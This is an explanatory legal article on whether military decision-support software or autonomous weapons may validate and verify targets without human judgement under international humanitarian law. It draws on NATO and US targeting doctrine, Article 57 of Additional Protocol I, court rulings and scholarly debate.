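# Whether military targeting systems can validate targets without human intervention under international humanitarian law

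## What is target validation, and where does it come in planning an attack?

Target validation is the step in military planning when a commander, or a board acting for the commander, decides that a proposed target is lawful to attack and that the rules of engagement allow it. Governments and headquarters issue rules of engagement to limit their troops' use of force; these rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. The law here is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war.

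Validation comes fairly late in planning. By the time a board reviews a target, analysts have found and located it, worked out what the enemy uses it for, and put the results in a target folder. Later, whoever carries out the attack still has to confirm that the target in front of them is the one the board approved. Software already helps with work before and after the board's decision. Whether it could make the decision itself, with no person judging the individual target, depends on what the decision involves, which published NATO and US doctrine describes in some detail.

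### The law behind the decision

Distinction is one of the three principles of IHL that matter most. It requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects. They may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

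Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio, so the expected harm and advantage must be weighed separately for each attack.

Precautions are the practical steps that attackers must take to protect civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons that limit the harm, and calling off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian. Attackers must do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires verification, and validation is one of the steps armed forces use to carry it out.

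More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. They include Russia, Ukraine, China and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Iran and Pakistan are not parties either. States outside the treaty are still bound by customary international law, the rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Most of the rules for civil wars are also customary. All three principles and the duty to verify are part of both customary law and the treaty, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

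NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires staff to presume, in cases of doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation to that sentence, on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. Two allies could therefore still apply different presumptions to the same limited evidence about a target.

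### One target through the NATO cycle

NATO plans attacks in a cycle of six phases: guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Suppose its analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds enemy rockets.

Before anyone has found the warehouse, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing political body, approves target sets, which are broad categories such as air defence forces or military supply and storage. A building outside these sets cannot go forward without a new request to the Council. Within those limits, the commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation, sets objectives. An annex to the operation plan then records who may validate targets, who may authorise attacks on them, and what counts as identifying them.

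In the next step, discovery, intelligence staff locate and identify things of interest. If the warehouse looks promising, it enters target development, the stage of planning in which analysts assemble what they know about a possible target. Basic development covers five points: identification, location, function, significance and description. A tank's function is obvious, but whether the warehouse is a military objective depends almost entirely on its function, since only the rockets inside make it one. NATO accepts that obvious military objectives can pass through development quickly and that complex ones, or those close to civilian structures, need more time and more intelligence collection. In intermediate development, analysts complete their assessment by estimating what losing the warehouse would do to the enemy's supply system and how the enemy might make up the loss.

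Intelligence staff then carry out quality control. They check the accuracy of the intelligence in the folder, coordinating with at least one level of command above the joint task force, and look for agreement across the wider intelligence community on what the warehouse is for. If the folder meets the standard, the warehouse goes on the candidate target list, pending validation.

Operations staff, not intelligence staff, lead validation. It normally takes place at a Target Validation Board chaired by the task force commander or a delegate, with support from intelligence officers and a legal adviser. The board considers whether striking the warehouse still serves the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind the folder are accurate and credible. Some of this repeats quality control, but the board works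 from an overview that the intelligence staff prepare. The commander makes the decision with the lawyer's advice and is responsible for it. NATO also calls for formal records of the decision and the advice. Each operation plan assigns the authority to validate, so who signs varies.

A warehouse that passes validation goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if a limit applies, such as a ban on daylight strikes. If the board learns that the building is a clinic, it belongs on the no-strike list.

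| List | What is on it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Possible targets still in development, not yet validated | NATO's central targeting unit in peacetime; probably the joint task force in a crisis |
| Joint target list | Validated targets that nobody has yet ordered an attack on | The task force commander, through the validation authority |
| Restricted target list | Validated targets with limits on when, how or whether to strike | Whoever imposed the limit, who alone can lift it |
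| No-strike list | People, places and things that law or policy protects | Normally the task force commander; removals may need higher approval |
| Target nomination list | Targets that commands or nations put forward for attack | The nominating command or nation |
| Joint prioritized target list | Targets that the commander has ordered the force to engage | The task force commander |
| Prioritized target list | One component's share of those targets, such as the air force's | The component commander who receives it |

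Validation does not authorise an attack, and it leaves most of the proportionality question open. The likely harm to the warehouse's neighbours depends on the weapon and on the direction and time of attack, which nobody has decided yet. In the third phase, specialists measure exact coordinates, match weapons to the building and estimate collateral damage. The estimate informs the commander's judgement on proportionality but does not replace it.

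A coordination board then weighs the warehouse against other nominated targets that need the same aircraft and munitions. The commander approves the resulting joint prioritized target list, which has the force of an order. If the expected civilian harm exceeds what the commander may accept, the case goes up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe or to the Council. The country whose aircraft would fly the mission can also refuse.

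Positive identification is the last check before the strike. NATO describes it as giving reasonable certainty that something with a defined function and location is a valid military objective. It can rely on anything from a pilot's eyesight to electronic signals and biometric data. It involves confirming that the particular person or object about to be struck is the one that someone judged lawful to attack, which Sari calls individuation, and checking that the judgement still holds. If trucks took the rockets away last night, the board's earlier validation no longer holds, even though it was sound at the time, and the crew must break off the attack once this becomes apparent. Junior commanders keep their own duties under IHL even when their superiors assign them a fully approved target.

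After the strike, staff assess the damage and may recommend hitting the warehouse again, which starts the cycle over.

The sequence is less orderly in practice than on paper. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and describes phases that overlap, run backwards or happen at the same time. Ekelhof also suggests that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. If that is roughly right, a validation board briefly reviews work that took other people much longer to produce, and a mistake about what the warehouse contains will usually have been made well before the board meets.

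### The American names for the same steps

US doctrine has much the same cycle with some different labels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes deliberate targeting as a process that produces targets staff have "vetted and validated". Vetting checks whether the intelligence in the target folder is accurate. Validation checks whether, given those facts, attacking the target would serve the plan and comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The American equivalent of NATO's prioritized list is the joint integrated prioritized target list.

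NATO's counterpart to vetting is quality control. The alliance removed the term "vetting" from its 2021 edition because it regards vetting as a national responsibility, although the chapter on target lists still refers to "vetted target intelligence". NATO also includes a gender adviser in target development, whereas the United States declined to make that adviser's review a condition of validation and requires review by intelligence, operations and legal staff.

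The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the detailed American standards in *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page instruction of May 2016 with an enclosure on vetting, validation and the management of target lists. NATO's list of related documents includes a later version, from August 2018, but only the 2016 version is public. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the instruction's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

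Vetting mostly involves establishing facts, while validation mostly involves applying rules and purposes to them. The distinction is useful when considering automation because a machine might be good at one and poor at the other.

### When there is no time for a board

All of this describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners already know about. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. If the target is a missile launcher that can drive away, staff may have only minutes. They work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. They locate the launcher, keep sensors on it so they don't lose the identification, check the rules of engagement and the collateral damage estimate, and get final approval, sometimes from one duty officer with a lawyer on call.

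The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish unscheduled targets, which are already on a target list but were not due for attack, from unanticipated targets, which are not on any list. An unscheduled target's earlier validation still applies, but staff must develop and validate an unanticipated target when it is found. They must meet the same general standards of diligence, though they may know less about the target before they strike. They may treat it as fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

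Commanders can also make many targeting decisions in advance, by category of target. NATO publishes a sample matrix for time-sensitive targets, which warrant immediate attack. Its row for a loaded Scud launcher sets the desired effect, the applicable rules of engagement, the acceptable risk, the permitted level of collateral damage and who may authorise the strike. Forces are to engage at once if the launcher is within range of NATO troops or key infrastructure. The officers on duty then mainly have to decide whether the vehicle on the screen is a loaded Scud launcher and whether anything around it changes the planned response. This is close to how people instruct an autonomous weapon.

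The NATO procedures cover dynamic targeting but not close combat. IHL still binds a soldier under fire, who has no target folder or targeting board to rely on. A formal validation step is therefore a method armed forces have chosen for planned attacks, and its absence does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

### Two kinds of machine, two meanings of "without human intervention"

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for people to decide on, but applies no force itself. A well-known example is the US military's Project Maven, which uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite imagery. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and defends ships against incoming missiles, can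 search, track, fire and assess the result without operator input.

Decision-support software and autonomous weapons are used at different points in the targeting cycle. The software can run in a headquarters, with access to many sources of intelligence and ample computing power, while a weapon is limited to what it carries. Sari therefore expects autonomous weapons, for the foreseeable future, to perform only tasks near the end of the process. The typical task is matching what the weapon senses against a target profile, a stored set of features such as a radar signature or the shape of a vehicle.

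"Without human intervention" can therefore mean two different things. With a planning tool, people still choose the munition, order the strike and perhaps fly the aircraft, but nobody would have examined the folder on the warehouse and judged the building a military objective. Software would move the entry from the candidate list to the joint target list, and everyone later in the process would rely on a legal judgement that no human had made.

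With an autonomous weapon, a human usually judges the category of target but not the individual target. Suppose a commander loads the profile of a Scud launcher into a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to strike, and releases it. The commander has decided that launchers of this type are lawful targets, but nobody has determined that the vehicle under the drone is a launcher rather than a fuel truck of similar shape, or that its crew has not just surrendered.

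The two could also be combined. Software would compile the target list and an autonomous weapon would attack the targets on it, so no person would judge an individual target between its discovery and the impact. Sari finds that no existing system automates the entire selection process.

There are therefore two questions to answer. The first is whether armed forces can comply with IHL if decision-support software alone decides that a particular person or object is a lawful target, and people then attack based on that decision. The second is whether they can comply if people approve a category of target in advance, and an autonomous weapon alone confirms in flight that what it is about to strike belongs to that category and is still lawful to attack.

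## What must an attacker verify, and how certain must they be?

An attack must satisfy the same verification rule whether software validates the target in a headquarters or a weapon does so in flight. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, rather than a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it.

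The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the first drafts of the Protocol, pairs this provision with Rule 16 of its 2005 study of customary law, under which each party to a conflict "must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives". Rule 16 places this duty on the warring party as a whole, whereas the treaty places it on particular people.

### What the words of the article require

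The duty to verify falls on those "who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol from 1974 to 1977, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically take such precautions. Switzerland attached a reservation to this part of the article when it ratified, and withdrew it in 2005. According to Sari, most states now read the phrase more broadly. Under the British military manual, anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack is responsible, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A speaker at a Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) likewise saw no minimum rank in the text, and put the duty on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution.

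Attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning the particular people or things they are going to strike, not the category these belong to. Sari traces this focus on the individual target to ICRC draft rules of 1958, under which attackers had to make sure that their objectives were "duly identified". Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in 2009, in the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. They examined the status of the people targeted in each incident and refused to judge the attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place.

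The article lists civilians and civilian objects first and military objectives second. This order is awkward because the law defines a civilian object as one that is not a military objective, so an attacker can't rule out that an object is civilian without deciding whether it is a military objective. The wording also omits civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, whom attackers may target while they do so. Sari therefore recommends first establishing that the person or object is a military objective, then checking whether another rule still prohibits the attack. The second step matters for a dam, for example, which the Protocol can protect even when it is a military objective.

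The "everything feasible" standard determines how much effort an attacker must put into verification. Attackers may take into account the risk to the troops who would gather more information, other demands on scarce surveillance aircraft, and how complete and reliable their existing information is. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that a party need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. The same strike could therefore be lawful for a force that has only binoculars but unlawful for one that had a surveillance drone reasonably available and did not use it.

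The article does not list the steps to take. The ICRC told the conference that it had kept the wording flexible so that states could make the rule more precise to suit the organisation of their own forces. Afghanistan regretted that commanders in the field would get so little guidance.

### Why an honest mistake need not break the rule

The article imposes a duty of conduct, so an attacker must make the required effort but need not guarantee the outcome. The negotiators considered a stricter duty. The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols* (1973) offered two alternative texts. Under the first, planners "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military, while under the second they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The accompanying commentary acknowledged that the second would give commanders greater scope.

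In 1971, some government experts complained that requiring commanders to identify targets was too heavy a burden when they lacked the intelligence to be certain. At the later conference, the United Kingdom preferred the second text because "shall ensure" implied an unrealistic, absolute obligation. Belgium drew on the civil law distinction between obligations as to means and obligations as to result. A doctor, for instance, must treat a patient carefully but is not obliged to cure them. The delegates rejected "shall ensure" and compromised on "everything feasible".

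Compliance with this rule therefore depends on what the attacker did and knew before the strike, so the outcome does not show whether anyone verified the target. A commander who does everything feasible to check a target has not broken the rule if it turns out to be a family home, but bombing a real arms depot on a hunch does break it. Quéguiner regards an attack on mere suspicion as a violation of the principle of distinction itself.

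### The four components of verification

To verify something is to establish it by evidence, and Sari derives four components from this. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, applies the legal definitions to it (legal characterisation), and confirms that the target about to be struck is the one the evidence concerns (individuation). The treaty article explicitly states only legal characterisation. The other three follow from the word "verify", from its object ("the objectives to be attacked"), and from the drafting history.

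Information can come from people or machines. The commentary on the *Draft additional protocols* mentions scouts, intelligence officers, radar, television, satellites and infra-red sensors. It says parties should not attack if they have no information about the existence or location of a military objective. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that commanders have to base their decisions on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time.

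More information helps only if it is accurate. The first precaution listed in the US Department of Defense's law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. Danish forces are to look for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. The enemy may also try to mislead the attacker, as Yugoslav forces did by setting out decoys during NATO's bombing in 1999. Using decoys is lawful as long as it does not draw fire onto civilians.

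An attacker can fail to identify the right person even when the intended target is clearly lawful. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces attacked buildings where they believed senior Iraqi leaders were, relying partly on the locations of satellite phones. Nobody doubted that some of those leaders were lawful targets, but a phone's owner may have passed it to someone else. US forces reportedly also used informants to check the electronic data. Quéguiner accepts that such techniques might have been enough if they had been reliable, but apparently they were not. In Quéguiner's view, an attack aimed at a specific individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function.

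The components fall at different points in the targeting cycle. Staff gather most of the information during discovery and target development, and test its reliability in quality control. The legal characterisation formally takes place at validation, and the commander confirms it when approving the prioritized list. Individuation comes from positive identification just before the strike, and in Sari's analysis the attacker has not discharged the whole duty until then. In dynamic targeting, staff gather information while fixing the target's position, whoever approves the strike makes the legal assessment, and tracking maintains individuation.

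Validation alone therefore cannot satisfy Article 57(2)(a)(i). The board examines a target folder, and somebody still has to match that folder to an actual building or person. The board may also meet days or weeks before the strike. By the time of the strike, the information may be out of date, or a source that looked reliable may have proved false. The legal conclusion depends on both current information and reliable sources.

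Passing the last military check does not guarantee that an attacker has met the legal duty to verify a target either. Ekelhof points out that forces can sometimes achieve formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not reveal whether the target is lawful.

### A warehouse and a three-week-old report

Suppose an informant reports that enemy forces are assembling attack drones in a warehouse on a small industrial estate. The report is three weeks old when planners consider it.

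The planners first gather more information. Satellite images and intercepted radio traffic may help, and so would flying a surveillance drone over the estate for an afternoon. If a drone is available and can fly there at acceptable risk, they need a good reason not to send it, because they must do everything feasible to verify the target, not just enough to form an opinion.

Next the analysts check whether the informant saw the workshop or only heard about it, and whether the second report comes from a different person or from someone repeating the first. The age of the report matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysts were 90 percent sure of the workshop when the report came in, and that one in ten such workshops moves out each week. Three weeks later, the chance that this one is still there is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, even though nothing has contradicted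 the report.

Another surveillance flight could restore much of the lost certainty. Suppose the drone films people unloading crates of a kind that analysts see four times as often at drone workshops as at ordinary warehouses. The odds that the workshop is there rise from about 2 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1, or 88 percent. If the film shows an empty building with its doors open, the odds fall sharply. In either case, the planners learn more from the new footage than they could from rereading the old report.

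The planners must then decide whether the warehouse is legally a military objective. A warehouse is not one by nature, so it must qualify through its location, purpose or use. If the enemy's forces assemble attack drones there, the building contributes effectively to military action, and the planners must ask whether destroying it now would bring a definite military advantage. A warehouse where a firm builds crop-spraying drones for farmers would look similar from the air but would be a civilian object. If the enemy has moved out and intends to return, the planners are relying on the building's purpose, meaning its intended future use, and need evidence of that intention. They must also check whether the building has special protection, for instance because a medical unit occupies part of it.

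Whoever carries out the strike must still individuate the target, which means establishing that the building in the sights is the one where people were unloading the crates. The estate may have three warehouses with the same grey roof, and the informant may have described one from the road while the coordinates in the folder, taken from a map, are for another.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

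If enemy air defences keep the surveillance drone away and the planners have exhausted every other feasible check, they are left with their 66 percent. Whether they may strike then depends on which state's standard they apply. Sari collects the main standards, and the last column of the table is an attempt to apply them to the warehouse.

| Source | Standard | The warehouse at 66 percent |
|---|---|---|
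| ICRC Commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Even slight doubt requires more information | No strike |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably no strike |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of substantial doubt | Probably no strike, if one chance in three counts as substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not | Meets the threshold |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief in good faith, beyond mere speculation | Possibly, if the commander holds that belief |
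| Schmitt and Schauss | Depends on the stakes | Depends on the advantage expected and on what else the building might be |

Only Norway's standard translates readily into a number, and reasonable lawyers could fill in several of the other rows differently.

Many lawyers reject the ICRC Commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. In a counterinsurgency, where fighters hide among civilians, slight doubt will almost always remain. Under Norway's standard, by contrast, an army that attacked every target at 51 percent certainty would be wrong nearly half the time. But the threshold matters only after the attacker has made every feasible check. With the drone on the runway and a clear sky, 66 percent certainty would not be enough under Norway's standard either.

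Expert groups that have written manuals on the subject decline to specify a threshold. In a manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances hold back. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, describes the necessary level of doubt as "unsettled".

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, argue that the certainty an attacker needs varies with the military advantage at stake and the harm that a misidentification would cause, so they reject a single fixed threshold. If the warehouse is either about to launch a hundred drones at a city tonight or holds only furniture, with nobody inside, a commander might reasonably act on 66 percent certainty. If it either produces a few drones a month or shelters displaced families, 66 percent is far too little. Sari considers this the better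 view. Schmitt and Schauss express it in formulae but warn against treating these as a mechanical calculation, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants software to apply the standard. A fixed threshold would be much easier to program than one that changes with each target.

If the required certainty falls as the expected military advantage rises, a commander who badly wants to destroy a target will tend to rate the advantage highly, and would then need less evidence that the target is lawful. The Protocol's rules on doubt contain no exception for valuable targets.

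### What attackers must presume when in doubt

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, attackers must consider that person to be one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. It covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, and in case of doubt attackers must presume that these are not contributing effectively to military action. These are only examples, so a commercial warehouse could also be covered, since storing goods is normally a civilian activity. The presumption would be hard to apply to an empty barracks, because barracks do not normally serve civilian purposes.

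Attackers can rebut these presumptions with evidence. According to the commentary on the *Draft additional protocols*, the presumption that people are civilians holds only as long as they look and behave as one would expect of civilians. A presumption decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which for the drone warehouse would mean no strike. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption, so the presumptions do not settle the disagreement over thresholds. A Norwegian lawyer, for example, could argue that at 66 percent there is no longer any doubt in the legal sense.

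The American reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine reflected the US Department of Defense's position, in the 2015 first edition of its manual, that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. The department added this presumption when it revised the manual on 31 July 2023, as Voss (2023) reports in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department also added a subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to its statement in Just Security (2023), *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Sari still cited the July 2023 edition in August 2026.

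The change was less popular with some of the people who have to apply it. One contributor to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's institute for the law of armed conflict, said it reversed the long-standing American position that such a presumption was neither legally required nor operationally advisable. Another Articles of War contributor, who had advised commanders on targets, objected that some doubt almost always exists, and that a lawyer can no longer tell the commander what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Every military practitioner this contributor had spoken to disliked the change. The objection is a strong one, but it applies equally to every state that has joined the Protocol. Those states have lacked a defined degree of certainty since 1977, and have used the various standards in the table instead.

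### What courts and inquiries have demanded

Courts have not set a percentage either, but they have required evidence. In the *Targeted Killings* case in 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on its government's policy of killing members of armed groups. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so the court applied customary law. It treated those members as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The court held that before an attack, the army must have information "which has been most thoroughly verified" about the person's identity and activity, and it described the army's burden of proof as heavy. Membership of a suspect category would not meet this standard, because the army must know who the particular person is and what they have done.

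In December 1991, forces under the Yugoslav army general Pavle Strugar shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. At his trial before the Yugoslavia tribunal, the defence raised the possibility that enemy forces had been inside the walls. In their 2005 judgment, the trial judges looked for credible intelligence to support this and found none. A possible military presence was not enough to make the Old Town's buildings military objectives.

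In 2019 the appeal judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the object was being used to contribute effectively to military action. Under this test, facts that come to light only after the attack do not count against a commander. But the test does not cover the whole duty to verify. The judges were deciding on an individual's criminal guilt, which the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt. An attacker could hold a reasonable belief on the information in hand and still have neglected an easy check that would have corrected it.

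The most general statement of the duty to verify targets comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2000, it reported that the duty is high but not absolute. It said a commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. The committee added that if precautions work adequately in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily show that they are inadequate in general.

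Someone could use that reasoning to defend an automated system by its overall record, though the committee was not a court and its report is not binding. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the judgments, in which the courts wanted evidence about the particular person or place. A good average across a campaign may show that the commander built a sound system, but not that anyone did everything feasible to check a particular warehouse.

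### Why verification continues until the strike

The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols* placed a separate duty on those who launch an attack because observations made during planning may have been partly wrong, and circumstances may have changed profoundly since. This duty became Article 57(2)(b) of the final treaty. Once it is apparent that they are not aiming at a military objective, attackers must call the attack off or suspend it.

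Attackers must also keep checking a target rather than wait for a mistake to become apparent. Quéguiner holds that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attackers must update their information to make sure that the target's character has not changed. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists because, for example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state explicitly that a target's inclusion on an approved list does not fulfil this duty. The Norwegian manual also requires forces that lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify that person again.

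New information about a target also has to reach the people planning the strike. According to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* (2026), the US government had intelligence that a former military building in Minab, Iran, had become a school, but the planners of the strike that killed almost 170 people there never received that intelligence.

How long the duty lasts depends on what the attacker can still do. The speaker at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law said it lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. A crew that can still steer a missile away from the warehouse has a reason to keep watching the doors. Once gunners have fired an unguided shell, they have no feasible precaution left to take.

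## Does the law require a human to do the verifying?

The Protocol does not say whether a human must verify a target or whether a machine may do it. Lawyers therefore argue from the wording and purpose of Article 57 and from the apparent assumptions behind neighbouring rules. Most agree that the duty binds people and that machines may collect information. They disagree about whether a machine may also conclude that a particular person or object is a lawful target.

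### What the ICRC reserves to people

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 with a new summary, makes the main institutional case for requiring a human. According to the summary, people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The body of the paper is more guarded. There the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, but holds that people must still determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. People must also judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with IHL.

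The reasoning starts from the fact that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through people. The ICRC adds that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective call for value judgements that can't be fully reduced to a formula. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he means to sell them for personal gain, attackers must not target him. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities, and attackers may target him while he does so. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A human sentry can't read the thief's mind either, but the example shows that the legal answer can depend on facts that no stored profile of "a person carrying rifles" contains.

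Sari replies that technical tasks cannot be separated from legal determinations. A weapon that detects a radar signal and matches it against a library, to a set level of confidence, is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both components of the duty to verify. Anyone who says that machines may not make the legal assessments in verification therefore has to specify which component they mean. This is a good answer to the sweeping sentence in the summary, but it is less effective against the body of the paper, because the ICRC could reserve legal characterisation for people and leave the other components to machines.

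Sari argues that if the law reserved every legal determination to humans, no autonomous weapon could ever comply with it. A weapon that finds its own target must perform at least the final step of singling out that target itself, because there is no particular target for anyone to examine when a person switches the weapon on. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. It asks states to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

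The ICRC's position can still allow some of these weapons. It requires commanders to satisfy themselves in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, and it would limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. If a naval officer knows that everything emitting a certain radar signal in a stretch of sea is an enemy warship, the officer has already determined that each possible strike is lawful, and the weapon only has to detect the signal.

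In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari objects that the ICRC itself rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance. The ICRC's position is less inconsistent than Sari suggests, because it makes an exception "to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, and these are the only objects it would allow autonomous weapons to attack.

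The ICRC and Sari could both accept a strike by a radar-hunting weapon over an empty sea. The ICRC would call the weapon's in-flight matching of a signal to a target a technical task, while Sari would call it part of verification. They disagree about objects that become military objectives through their use, such as a civilian truck that carries soldiers. The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons to attack these, but Sari would if the system could verify such targets well enough. As the ICRC applies it, the non-delegation claim therefore requires a person to decide what a weapon may strike and under what conditions, but not to look at each target.

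### The argument from "those who plan or decide upon an attack"

In a paper for an ICRC expert meeting in 2016, Richard Moyes argued that Article 57 requires a human to apply legal judgement to each attack on a specific military objective at a specific time. As Sari reports the argument, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are human beings, and programming a machine to make the judgement instead would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". Dustin Lewis wrote in 2022 that armed forces can use AI lawfully only if humans alone exercise and implement international law. Sadjad Soltanzadeh goes further and holds that delegating respect for legal norms to a machine is logically impossible, however capable the machine becomes.

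The usual reply distinguishes who owes a duty from how it is carried out. A company that must keep proper accounts can hire a bookkeeper or buy software, but it remains liable if the accounts are wrong. Tim McFarland finds no explicit legal requirement that a human, rather than software, complete any step of the targeting process. Marco Sassòli agrees that all the rules of IHL address humans, but he argues that planners may be far from the attack in time and place as long as they define the parameters on which the machine attacks and make sure it has the information to apply them. Robert Frau finds no rule of international law that prohibits non-human actors from making attack decisions.

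William Boothby makes a weaker version of the same point. Article 57(2) opens by stating that certain precautions "shall be taken", and he concludes from this passive wording that the provision does not specify who or what must take them. That may be true of the opening words, but the next line places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

The history of the article suggests that verification is not a duty someone must perform personally, in the way that a judge may ask a clerk to research the law but must decide the verdict. If it were, Moyes would be right. The ICRC deliberately kept the wording flexible, and its 1973 commentary listed reconnaissance by technical means, as well as by people, among the ways to identify a target. Commanders have also never verified most targets personally. They rely on analysts, pilots and instruments, and they are accountable for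 whether that reliance is reasonable.

Moyes could respond that the analysts and pilots are people too, with legal duties of their own, and that one of them may notice a school bus that nobody had asked about. This is a real difference, but it concerns how well a machine does the job, which the text of Article 57 does not settle. The text does establish that somebody must have planned or decided upon the attack, and that this person owes the duty to verify. An armed force could not escape Article 57 by automating so much of the process that it could no longer name anyone who planned or decided upon the attack.

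Following Frau, Sari also cites the French version of the treaty, which refers to "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque". He reads this phrase as not confined to natural persons, unlike the English and Spanish versions. This adds little to his argument, which requires only a distinction between the person who owes the duty and the means that person uses. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters presume that equally authentic versions mean the same thing and, where a difference remains, look for the meaning that best reconciles them. Human planners fit every version. If the French text did cover machines, it would also impose the duty on them, contrary to Sari's own insistence that the law of targeting imposes its obligations on humans.

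### Whether the law demands discretion

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, and that automated systems cannot exercise it. Sari lists them among the few who accept that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Similarly, in administrative law, an official required by statute to decide each application on its merits breaks the law by fixing the answer beforehand and refusing to look at the file. A commander who loads a target profile and leaves the system to apply it has arguably also decided in advance, without considering each target.

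Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) give the best reply in *Out of the Loop*, although they mostly discuss proportionality. They were responding to the campaign group Human Rights Watch's claim that no one could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind a proportionality judgement. In their view, the law requires a reasonable decision, whether made by a human or through a machine, and does not require perfection or a particular psychological process from either. People still exercise discretion when they decide to launch a weapon into a particular environment, set its limits, or change those limits remotely during the mission.

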